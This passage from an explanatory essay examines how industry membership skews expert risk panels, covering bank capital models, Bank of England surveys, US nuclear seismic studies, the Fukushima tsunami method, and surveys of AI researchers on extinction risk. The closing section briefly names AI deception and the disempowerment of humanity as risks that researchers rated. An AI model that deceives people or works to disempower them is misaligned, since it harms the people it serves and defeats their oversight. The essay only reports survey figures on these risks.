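A rough calculation suggests how strong the selection effect would have to be. Suppose the people missing from the list were all pessimists who bought no additional or more expensive homes. To bring the whole workforce's rate in 2005 down from 12.1 to the analysts' 7.0, these pessimists would have to make up a share x of the workforce such that

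12.1 × (1 − x) = 7.0,

which gives x = 42%. It is hard to believe that so many people foresaw the crash and stayed away from the conference. A well-informed minority of 5% could easily have gone unnoticed, however.

Someone recruiting a panel on mortgage risk in 2006 might well have used the same list, and the panel would have been knowledgeable and sincere but probably wrong. Senior tobacco scientists privately accepted a danger that their employers denied, but most of these bankers seem to have held no such private belief. Their optimism could have come from selection or influence, and we cannot tell which from their house purchases.

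### When the estimate determines the cost

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. An international agreement reached in Basel in 1988 set the same capital requirement for almost all company loans, 8% of the amount lent. This encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, whose loans paid more interest but required no more capital.

The Basel II agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own risk models. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within a year, and a formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. Regulators have to approve the model, but the bank designs it and supplies the data. Regulators wanted to use what banks knew about their borrowers, much as an organiser wants industry insiders on an expert panel.

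The capital formula also gave banks a reason to report low probabilities of default. For a typical unsecured loan with a 0.38% probability of default, the formula requires capital equal to 5.19% of the loan. If the correct probability is 0.54%, the requirement should be 6.09%. On a €100 million loan, the lower estimate reduces the required capital by about €0.9 million.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig measured the effect of this incentive in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021). Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach, but these banks held about half of the loans. They moved their loans to it in batches as regulators approved each model. While a batch was waiting for approval, the bank still estimated its borrowers' default probabilities, but those estimates did not affect its capital requirement.

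A company could therefore have loans from two banks, one whose estimate affected how much capital it had to hold and one whose estimate did not. Both banks estimated how likely the company was to default within a year. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

The next table compares all the loans made by the 45 banks between 2008 and 2012.

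| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Capital implied by the formula, per €100 lent | €3.90 | €4.70 |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks reported too few expected defaults in every year when the estimates affected their capital. Their other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. A recession that surprised everyone should have made both sets of estimates too optimistic.

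The underestimate was largest for the loans that banks rated safest. In the safest quarter, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates throughout would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

### Honest error or convenient reporting

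Banks can report low risk estimates honestly. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the cheapest loan, that bank will probably win the customer. Banks therefore tend to end up with customers whose risk they have underestimated, even if every bank reports exactly what it believes. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Behn and colleagues accept that it may have contributed to the low estimates.

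Banks charged higher interest on the loans for which they reported lower risk, even when lending to the same company in the same year. The winner's curse should instead lead to cheap loans, and a bank that really thought a borrower was safer would have had little reason to charge it more. This evidence is less complete than the rest because the researchers had to work out interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Interest rates also depend on things other than risk, such as how much competition a bank faces.

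Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities of default for the same company. There is no obvious reason why honest forecasting mistakes would be larger when a bank is short of capital.

Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when the new rules began to apply to them, so there was no sign that banks had crudely rewritten old figures. The problem was worse in new lending. By 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have left out unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. A loan officer could do this without quite admitting it, so convenient reporting and sincere self-deception may be hard to tell apart.

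*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) examined syndicated loans, which several banks share. Each bank reported to American regulators its own probability that the borrower would default. The study covered 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013, and compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan at the same time. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

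Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. For each percentage point by which a bank's capital ratio was lower, its reported default probabilities were about 0.07 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the 0.7% default probability of the median loan in the study.

Plosser and Santos tried to rule out more innocent explanations. Poor skill would make a bank's estimates inaccurate, but not consistently low. A bank that is bold about risk might hold little capital and sincerely see little danger, so Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. The same bank still reported lower risk when its capital ratio was lower, which a stable attitude cannot explain. Banks might also join only the loans they are unusually optimistic about. But for newly made loans, the pattern was at least as strong among the banks that arranged them, which had other reasons to take part,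 including fees.

The link with capital was also weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where outsiders know more and a bank has less discretion. And the estimates from banks with little capital were worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. Both findings suggest that these banks did not report everything they knew.

The median of several banks' estimates can be wrong, however. If all 15 banks had understated risk by the same amount, Plosser and Santos would have found no difference between them. The German study avoids this weakness because it compares banks' estimates with actual defaults.

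The two studies also differ on which loans were most affected. Behn and colleagues found the largest underestimates among the safest loans, whereas Plosser and Santos found that a shortage of capital had more effect on estimates for the riskiest third. Both explanations rely on the capital formula, under which a small change in the estimate for a safe loan saves as much capital as a larger change for a risky one. Since the same motive can account for opposite results, neither result is strong evidence for it. The link between low estimates and scarce capital, which appears in both countries, is more persuasive.

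Banks' risk estimates often differ for reasons unrelated to strategy. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks gave substantially different default probabilities for the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) associates such differences with banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

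The German banks' estimates went wrong for a different reason from the mortgage staff's. The banks produced reasonable estimates when no capital depended on them, so they had much of the relevant knowledge, whereas the mortgage staff apparently had no better estimate to give.

### A survey of the firms themselves

Since 2008 the Bank of England has used its Systemic Risk Survey to ask financial firms what they think could go wrong. It runs the survey twice a year, and the respondents are usually executives in charge of risk management or the firm's funding. The target group includes banks, insurers, hedge funds, asset managers and pension funds, and more recently some large companies outside finance. Every reply has equal weight. The firms have a stake in the system they are assessing, and the Bank now has supervisory power over many of them.

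Firms taking the survey list the five risks they think would do the most damage to the UK financial system if they happened, and say which would be hardest to manage. They then rate the probability of a "high-impact event" from very low to very high, and report their confidence in the system's stability over the next three years.

The pilot took place in July 2008, two months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. The Bank of England (2009) received 33 replies, a response rate of 54%. UK banks replied at a higher rate (69%) than hedge funds (44%) or asset managers (40%). The table compares the pilot with the next survey, in May 2009, after the government had twice stepped in to support the banks.

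| Answer | July 2008 | May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a financial institution among the five risks | 88% | 24% |
| Economic downturn among the five risks | 61% | 82% |
| Very confident in the system's stability | 36% | 15% |
| Not very confident | 3% | 18% |

In 2008 the firms identified the danger but badly underestimated what it would do. Almost nine in ten named the kind of event that was about to happen, but Northern Rock and Bear Stearns had already collapsed, so naming another failure took little foresight. The question was also about how much damage an event would do, not how likely it was. At least a third of respondents did think a high-impact event had a high or very high probability, yet only one of the 33 firms (3%) was less than fairly confident that the system would remain stable.

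Later surveys also suggest that respondents follow events more than they anticipate them. Confidence was lowest in the second half of 2009, about a year after the worst of the crisis. According to the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), only 6% of firms named the failure of a financial institution as a risk in late 2022. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed the following March, and the share rose to 17% by early 2024, then fell to 2% by early 2026. The low figure in 2022 may not have been a mistake, because the survey covers the UK system and those failures did most of their damage elsewhere.

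Respondents' rating of the short-term probability of a high-impact event reached its highest level in the second half of 2019, just before Covid. This looks like the survey's best success, but the survey does not define such an event, and Britain was about to leave the European Union, so most firms probably had something other than a virus in mind. Verbal ratings are also difficult to score, because nobody can say how often a disaster should follow a rating of "high". The Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2011) show that 54% of respondents rated the short-term probability high or very high in late 2011.

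### What anonymity cannot reach

The Bank of England (2025) promises respondents that it will not share their individual answers outside the Bank. This keeps a firm's answers from competitors and newspapers, but the Bank can still see who said what. Full anonymity could therefore make some answers more candid.

The possible gain from anonymity depends on how much people are hiding. Suppose an industry's staff believe that a disaster has a 5% probability but say 3%, while outside experts say 15%. Perfect anonymity would raise the staff's answer to 5%, still 10 percentage points below the outside estimate. If the staff already say what they believe, anonymity would change nothing. Mortgage staff in 2006 probably mostly believed what they said, since many were buying more property at the time.

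A better response rate would not have helped either. The Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey* (2012) received replies from every firm it approached, which removes non-response bias but cannot correct an error that the firms share. The Bank also compares the answers with its own assessment, partly to find risks that firms have failed to mention. That comparison can expose a shared error only if the Bank's staff have not made it too.

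## Expert panels in nuclear safety: earthquakes and tsunamis

An error that a whole industry shares is harder to correct once engineers have built it into a structure. A nuclear plant's owner has to decide how strong an earthquake, or how high a tsunami, the plant should withstand. Where the worst events are centuries apart, the records are too short to determine this, so engineers use experts' judgements directly in the safety calculation.

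In the United States in the 1980s, the nuclear regulator and the utilities each paid for a study of the same earthquake risks, and the estimates differed widely. In Japan, a committee that included utility staff wrote the method that the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant used to estimate how high a tsunami could be.

### How opinions become a hazard curve

A seismic hazard curve gives the probability that the ground at a site will shake at least as hard as any chosen level within a year. Engineers often measure shaking by its peak acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Jean Savy of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, calculated these points on the curve for a physics laboratory at Princeton:

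| Peak acceleration | Chance per year of at least this much shaking |
|---|---|
| 0.06g | 1 in 500 |
| 0.08g | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.13g | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.19g | 1 in 5,000 |

In a large study, no single expert supplies the whole curve. Some experts map the zones where earthquakes start and estimate how often they happen in each zone and how large they can get. Others estimate how hard an earthquake of a given size and distance would shake the site. An analyst then combines the answers, using a formula that in simplified form is

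P(a) = 1 − exp(−Σ νᵢqᵢ(a)).

Here P(a) is the probability that shaking reaches level a within a year, νᵢ is the expected number of earthquakes per year in zone i, and qᵢ(a) is the probability that one of them shakes the site to level a or more. If the only zone has an earthquake every 50 years, and 1% of its earthquakes would shake the site at 0.2g or more, the yearly rate of such shaking is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

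Different experts' answers produce different curves. The analyst gives each curve a weight, often the same for all, and summarises them with a mean or a median. This choice can greatly change the result. If five experts' answers imply yearly probabilities of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 92 in 100,000, the median is 2 in 100,000 and the mean is 20. Without the fifth expert, both would be 2. The mean of 20 is also far from all five experts' estimates.

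### Two studies of the same power plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the nuclear regulator, the NRC, to assess the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Livermore to estimate the hazard at all 69 sites with operating nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC also recommended that the industry carry out its own study, partly to provide "a coordinated utility position", according to *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994). A consortium of utilities paid their research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), to do this study, which covered 56 of the sites.

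Livermore used 11 individual experts on where and how often earthquakes happen, and five on ground motion. These experts filled in questionnaires and had little contact with one another. EPRI grouped its earthquake experts into six teams. For ground motion, it relied on a few people at one consulting company, who held workshops to gather information, then chose three models and weighted them.

Livermore's mean curves were much higher than EPRI's at most sites, but the medians were closer. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which had its own nuclear sites, compared the medians in *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992). The table shows the ratio of Livermore's median estimate to EPRI's for shaking of 0.2g, with and without one of Livermore's five ground-motion specialists, whom DOE identified only as Expert 5.

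| Sites | Middle site, with Expert 5 | Middle site, without | Average of sites, with Expert 5 | Average of sites, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| On rock | 1.75 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| On soil | 1.68 | 1.24 | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| All except the Gulf Coast | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.22 |

At the middle site, Livermore's median was 67% higher than EPRI's with Expert 5 included and 6% higher with Expert 5 excluded, so one of the five experts accounted for about nine tenths of the gap there. A few sites with much larger gaps, many of them apparently on soil or near the Gulf Coast, kept the average ratio high even without Expert 5.

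DOE recommended using the median curves without Expert 5. One reviewer of a draft had complained that including this expert raised the acceleration used for design by 25–40%. DOE would have had to design for the stronger shaking, so it had a stake in which expert was left out. Closer agreement with EPRI also doesn't prove that Expert 5 was wrong, because EPRI's estimates could have been too low. DOE itself cited comparisons with historical earthquakes suggesting that some of EPRI's teams had underestimated how often earthquakes happen.

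### Same panel, different questions

The means differed more than the medians because a small share of very high curves dominated Livermore's average. At most sites, fewer than 15% of Livermore's curves were above its mean. Many of the very high curves resulted from how Livermore had asked its questions.

Seismologists describe the number of earthquakes N of at least magnitude m with the relation

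log₁₀ N = a − bm.

Livermore had asked its experts for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each, which can hide implausible earthquake rates. Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000 years. If the expert also thinks that a could be as high as 3.5 and b as low as 0.8, these modest-looking margins together imply such an earthquake every 126 years. They also imply two earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, instead of one a decade. Local records might rule that out at once, but an expert who supplied only a and b might never notice the conflict.

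In 1992 Livermore went back to its experts and interviewed them individually. It gave each expert curves based on recorded earthquakes and asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but every expert's uncertainty shrank. Livermore also collected new ground-motion estimates after a workshop on recent research. Together, the two sets of new estimates cut the mean hazard at 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30, according to Sobel, and brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's.

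The same panel can therefore give very different estimates. Livermore had explained the flaw in the earlier questions before asking the new ones, and the experts may have sensed that it expected narrower answers. But the revised questions addressed a real mathematical problem, so deference alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

A gap between the mean and median remained after the revision, and disagreement was widest for the most violent and least familiar earthquakes. At the Arkansas plant, the first in Sobel's tables, the revised mean was about 2.4 times the median for shaking of 0.05g and about 10 times for 1g.

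### Did it matter who paid?

The utility-funded study gave the lower estimates, as one would expect if industry money or staff led to reassuring answers. But DOE found that the two studies had used some of the same experts and had received broadly similar answers from them. It thought the main difference was in how each study had assessed uncertainty. The lower estimates are therefore hard to explain just by the utilities having recruited calmer experts than the regulator did.

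In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. Its seven members included a government seismologist, a professor, several consultants and a manager from Pacific Gas & Electric, a utility with a nuclear plant. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee concluded that seismic hazard studies differed mainly because of their procedures rather than disagreements about earth science. It also admitted that nobody had fully explained the gap between the Livermore and EPRI results, and it chose not to check either study for specific errors.

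Their conclusion does not rule out sponsor influence, because a sponsor can affect the procedure. EPRI let one small group choose the ground-motion models, and DOE noted that Livermore's larger set covered a much wider range of opinion. There is no evidence in the comparison that EPRI did this to get a low estimate. But whatever the motive, a study with fewer models is less likely to include an alarming one.

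### The SSHAC procedure

The committee first separated three roles that earlier studies had tended to mix. A proponent argues for a particular theory. An evaluator weighs all the credible theories against the data without championing any. An integrator works out the range of answers that the whole community of informed specialists would give, and how much support each deserves.

Separating proponents from evaluators can let a panel use insiders without letting them decide the result. Budnitz and colleagues recommended that people with a motive to distort their judgements serve as proponents, not evaluators. A utility's engineer could then argue that a plant is safer than it looks. The panel could test that argument but would leave the engineer's own probability out of the average.

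The amount of work depends on how important and controversial the question is. The committee described four levels of study.

| Level | Who makes the final judgement | How they learn what others think |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator | Reads published work and talks informally to researchers |
| 2 | An integrator | Also questions proponents and local experts directly |
| 3 | An integrator | Also brings them together to debate, often in workshops |
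| 4 | A panel of evaluators and the integrator who leads it | Panel members debate, give individual estimates and advise on the combined result |

At Level 4 the integrator is usually a small team, since few people understand earthquakes, probability and the management of arguments equally well. The study has seven steps:

1. The team selects the technical questions that matter enough to need a panel.
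2. It searches the literature and asks scientific societies, government bodies and knowledgeable experts for names, then chooses people by written criteria.
3. The experts meet to clarify the questions and make sure that they all have the same data.
4. Specialists train them to express uncertainty as probabilities and warn them about common biases, such as overconfidence.
5. The experts hear from proponents and debate the evidence, and then each gives estimates in an individual interview.
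6. They see one another's estimates and may revise their own. The team combines the results and asks the panel to challenge them.
7. The team documents the reasoning as well as the numbers.

For a study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, the organisers chose experts using criteria that included relevant expertise, time for the work and a willingness to stop acting as a proponent. They also wrote rules for removing members who championed a single theory, arrived unprepared or were hostile to colleagues. Setting such rules in advance makes it harder to remove people merely because their answers are inconvenient.

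Each expert first gives a personal estimate and its uncertainty, then describes what the wider community would conclude if everyone had seen the same evidence. The committee thought experts could often agree on the second answer even when they disagreed on the first. In its trial workshops, specialists who would have chosen different ground-motion models gave very similar weights to the full set of models.

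### When to discount an outlier

The committee expected most panels to end with equal weights. Equal weights make sense if the experts are equally credible, have seen the same evidence and form a fair sample of their field. An outlier can make the sample unrepresentative. One expert in an earlier study treated earthquakes of the most destructive intensity as certain to occur across a whole region. If only one specialist in 100 holds this view, a five-member panel that includes that specialist gives it 20% of the weight instead of 1%.

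In the earlier example, the first four experts averaged 2 in 100,000 and the fifth said 92. Giving the fifth expert 1% of the weight and the others 99% lowers the mean from 20 to

0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 92 = 2.9.

This correction is reasonable if the expert really is alone, but riskier if others in the field share the opinion and the organiser failed to invite them. The committee wanted the organiser to consult the panel and let the outlier argue that the position was representative. It defined an outlier partly as someone who could not support an unusual estimate with solid data or reasoning.

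Budnitz and colleagues saw little need to discount an expert whose estimate was unusually low, since it would barely affect the mean. If the fifth expert had said zero instead of 92, the mean would have been 1.6, close to the others' average of 2. This is sensible for a single expert, but an organiser who follows the rule will question experts with high estimates more often than those with low ones. The main danger with a panel full of industry staff is that many members will give estimates that are a little too low, so that no single one stands out.

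### Reviewers who take part

In ordinary peer review, reviewers see a report when it is nearly finished and too expensive to redo. The committee preferred reviewers to follow a complex study from the start, so they could object to a biased panel or a badly worded question while the organisers could still change it. It accepted that reviewers who help shape a study lose some independence.

Reviewers' independence also depends on who appoints them. Under the committee's instructions for studies at Levels 1 to 3, the project leader chooses the reviewers, "perhaps in conjunction with the Project Sponsor". A utility that pays for a study may therefore help choose its reviewers.

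Later guidance kept the basic structure. The NRC published practical guidelines fifteen years after the original report. A later update clarified the terms, strengthened the rules for Level 3 studies, explained Levels 1 and 2 more fully and set out a stricter way to decide when an old study needs revising. According to the NRC, US plants reassessed their earthquake hazards using Level 3 studies after the Fukushima accident. The integrators make the final judgement in a Level 3 study, so an organiser worried about industry influence should look at who they are as well as who attends the workshops.

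### Does the procedure work?

The best evidence for recruiting industry experts is that it has helped the utilities, the regulator and the Department of Energy work from the same estimates instead of arguing over whose study to believe. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* describes a model that experts from industry, government and universities developed together to replace those in use since the late 1980s.

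The trial workshops also cleared up disagreements that turned out to be misunderstandings. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." This agreement is encouraging if the experts reached it by reading the same data and correcting one another's mistakes. But the committee warned that strong personalities and negotiation can produce false agreement, and a panel's satisfaction with the process does not show which kind of agreement it reached.

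A National Academies panel that reviewed the procedure thought that choosing experts wisely and handling their discussions skilfully could improve a study. The panel based this on informed opinion rather than a trial. To test it properly, researchers would give two separately recruited panels the same question, have both follow the procedure, and measure how far apart their answers were. If one panel came from industry and the other from universities, researchers could also measure how much of the gap between the two groups' estimates the procedure removes.

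Two panels that agree could both be wrong. Suppose both estimate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a given level of shaking at each of 69 sites. Over 40 years, that implies 69 × 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.28 such events in total and, if the sites are independent, a 76% chance of none. If the true risk were four times higher, the chance of none would still be 33%. Forty years without such an event would therefore do little to reveal the error, and with so few outcomes it is hardly possible to weight experts by their track records.

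New data can still change the estimates. The Livermore and EPRI results converged in the 1990s, but the NRC later reported in *Issue 199* that the earthquake hazard at some plants in the central and eastern United States might be larger than earlier studies had suggested. It nevertheless considered the plants safe.

### The tsunami panel before Fukushima

In Japan, the 2011 tsunami tested a panel's method only nine years after its publication. In February 2002 the tsunami subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional body, issued a method for estimating how high a tsunami could be at a nuclear plant. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied it to Fukushima Daiichi and got 5.4 to 5.7 metres above the local reference level. In *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), TEPCO reported that it then raised pumps and made buildings more watertight.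 In 2009 it repeated the calculation with newer data on the seabed and tides, got up to 6.1 metres, and adapted the seawater pumps to that height.

On 11 March 2011, the tsunami flooded the area around Fukushima Daiichi's main reactor buildings to about 14 to 15 metres above the reference level. The ground there was about 10 metres above that level. The water disabled most of the plant's backup power, and three reactors melted down.

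Twelve of the subcommittee's 41 members (29%) came from power companies, including three from TEPCO, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Power industry formulated tsunami guidelines for N-plants* (2011). This count dates from just after the accident, and the membership may have been different in 2002. It also leaves out any members whose institutes or engineering firms depended on utilities for work, so it may understate the industry's presence.

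### The forecast and the questionnaire

Five months after the subcommittee published its method, a government research body issued a more worrying forecast. It judged that an earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance at about 20% over 30 years for the whole zone and about 6% for any one stretch. A 6% chance over 30 years averages about 1 in 500 per year, which is far too high for a nuclear plant's operator to ignore if the tsunami could flood the plant.

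TEPCO did not immediately redesign its defences around the forecast. It said the civil engineers would consider the forecast in their work on a probabilistic method, which began in 2003. That method combined competing scenarios much as the American studies had, and the engineers weighted the disputed ones using a questionnaire sent to tsunami and earthquake experts.

Some invented answers help to show how much the utilities' staff could have affected such weights. Suppose that 41 people reply, with the same mix of employers as the subcommittee. The 29 from outside the power companies give a 60% weight to the scenario of a large tsunami starting off Fukushima, and the 12 from power companies give it none. The average weight is

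(29 × 60% + 12 × 0%) ÷ 41 = 42%.

The scenario's contribution to the mean hazard falls by 29%, which is small compared with the uncertainties in such a calculation. The median could change far more. If no other scenario produces a wave high enough to flood the plant, the median probability of flooding is above zero when the scenario's weight is 60%, but zero when it is 42%. Using the median limits the influence of one extreme expert, as DOE wanted, but it can also leave out a danger that a large minority of experts take seriously.

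The height that TEPCO had prepared for came from the 2002 method, not from the questionnaire. But in 2008, TEPCO's staff received a calculation, based on the government forecast, of a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Instead of ordering new defences, senior managers asked the civil engineering society to study the matter further. The society had not finished when the tsunami came.

In *Staff Perceptions of Tsunami Risk on the Fukushima Coast* (2024), Okuyama used court records and other investigative material to compare what TEPCO's employees and executives thought about the danger from tsunamis in 2008 and 2009. The most junior employee in the comparison was the most worried, and concern fell as rank rose. Okuyama attributes this partly to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort behind Akerlof and Dickens's model of workers who deny danger. The records cover a small number of people,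 and witnesses in a trial have reasons to describe their earlier beliefs carefully. But Feynman found a similar pattern among the space shuttle's engineers and managers, and it means that the number of TEPCO staff on a panel is a poor guide to the views the panel will hear, because those views also depend on which staff are chosen.

### What the parliamentary commission found

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and that TEPCO and its regulators could have prevented it. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all electricity there.

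The commission criticised the civil engineers' method, judging the process behind it unclear and the power companies' involvement improper. The regulator had accepted the method as a standard without checking that it was sound. The commission also accused TEPCO of using probabilities selectively, citing a low calculated risk as a reason not to act while arguing that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to justify new defences.

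These findings concern regulatory oversight as well as the choice of experts. An industry-dominated committee can do only limited harm if a regulator examines its work and is competent to reject it. At Fukushima, the utilities helped write the method, TEPCO applied it to its own plant, and the regulator failed to check the work independently.

### Replies to the charge of industry capture

TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, repeatedly said after the accident that the company had followed "established standards". This is a weak defence against the charge of biased recruitment, because the subcommittee had written the standard in question.

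A better reply is that the 12 power company staff could not have outvoted the other 29 members, and that the subcommittee's chair, Nobuo Shuto, was an academic tsunami specialist. The staff could still have had disproportionate influence by supplying data, preparing drafts or deciding which questions seemed practical. Establishing whether they did would require knowing who proposed each part of the method and who objected, which a membership list does not show.

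Others argue that the science was not good enough. Few seismologists expected an earthquake as large as the one in 2011, which had a magnitude of about 9, and an independent panel would probably have missed it too. When the Japan Society of Civil Engineers introduced its revised method in 2016, it said that tsunami research had advanced rapidly since the disaster. Some experts had also doubted the government's 2002 forecast, partly because there were few past earthquakes to support it.

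Japanese courts gave this argument some support. They acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, after the trial court found that the forecast had not been reliable enough to oblige them to stop the reactors. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for damages. It reasoned that a sea wall based on the forecast would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger than forecast and came from more directions. These rulings concern legal responsibility, which can require stronger proof than a decision to take precautions.

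The limits of science help explain why nobody predicted the 2011 earthquake, but they are a weaker explanation for why the plant was prepared for a wave of only about 6 metres. TEPCO calculated a wave of 15.7 metres using the earthquake in the 2002 forecast, which was smaller than magnitude 9. A panel with no utility staff might still have rejected that forecast, but once TEPCO had the calculation, it could have protected the backup power supply while the experts continued to argue.

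## How AI risk estimates change with the group surveyed

No AI catastrophe has yet tested experts' estimates the way the 2011 tsunami tested the Japanese engineers' method, so readers have to judge a survey of AI experts largely by its participants and questions. These vary so much that one survey can lead to headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction, while another can lead to headlines that hardly any of them worry about it.

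### The main surveys

The 5% figure comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's team wrote in 2023 to every researcher it could reach who had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

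In 2024 a team at University College London emailed researchers whose AI papers were on a preprint site, which hosts work before peer review. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a much smaller group and compared safety researchers, academics and people in industry. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field mostly invited conference authors, but also PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers.

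Other organisers deliberately sought specialists in AI's dangers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) polled the AI safety leaders attending. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

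| Group surveyed | Date | Invited | Analysed | In industry | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | – | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% (10% for one wording) |
| Authors of AI preprints | 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | Under 23% | Greatest single worry about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Mostly conference authors | Published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 16% | Are catastrophic risks overstated? (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Mean 3.13 |
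| AI risk specialists (Delphi) | Late 2025 | 826 through two of four channels | 272 | – | Probability of a catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 risks |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | – | 59 | – | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Tournament forecasters | Published 2023 | – | – | – | Probability of extinction from AI this century | About 3% |

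The 23% for preprint authors includes government staff, so the share working in companies was lower.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Like the signatures on the July 2026 staff statement, these answers do not measure how likely people think a disaster is, so they cannot show that risk estimates have risen since 2023.

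To detect a rise in risk estimates, organisers would have to ask similar people the same question each time. Grace's surveys come closest to this. In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5% on at least one question, even though the team recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two.

### How 3% and 5% can both be true

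A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. If everyone surveyed felt this way, the median estimate of extinction risk would be 5%, but no one would name extinction as their greatest worry.

The Delphi panel's answers show that the two kinds of question can produce very different results. Its members put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, at 21.5% within five years, but only 21.6% of the experts included dangerous capabilities among their three greatest concerns. The two groups differed because experts estimated probabilities only for the risks they knew about, whereas everyone chose three concerns from the full list.

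Among Field's respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

The London figure of 3.4% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, including separate ones for "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Grace's question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so a fairer comparison might combine all three, for a total of at most 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. Even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers.

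Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* overstates the London result by presenting it as evidence that AI researchers are not concerned, when respondents were asked only for their greatest worry. Headlines about a 5% chance of extinction exaggerate researchers' concern about extinction. Grace accepts that the respondents behind that figure may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment or other terrible outcomes that people would survive.

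The Delphi panel's probabilities are much higher than those from the forecasting tournaments, but its definition of a catastrophe was also much broader. A million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or damage to democracy on a civilisational scale would each count. Tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The type of expert may explain part of the gap, because subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, but the questions differ too much to tell how large that part is.

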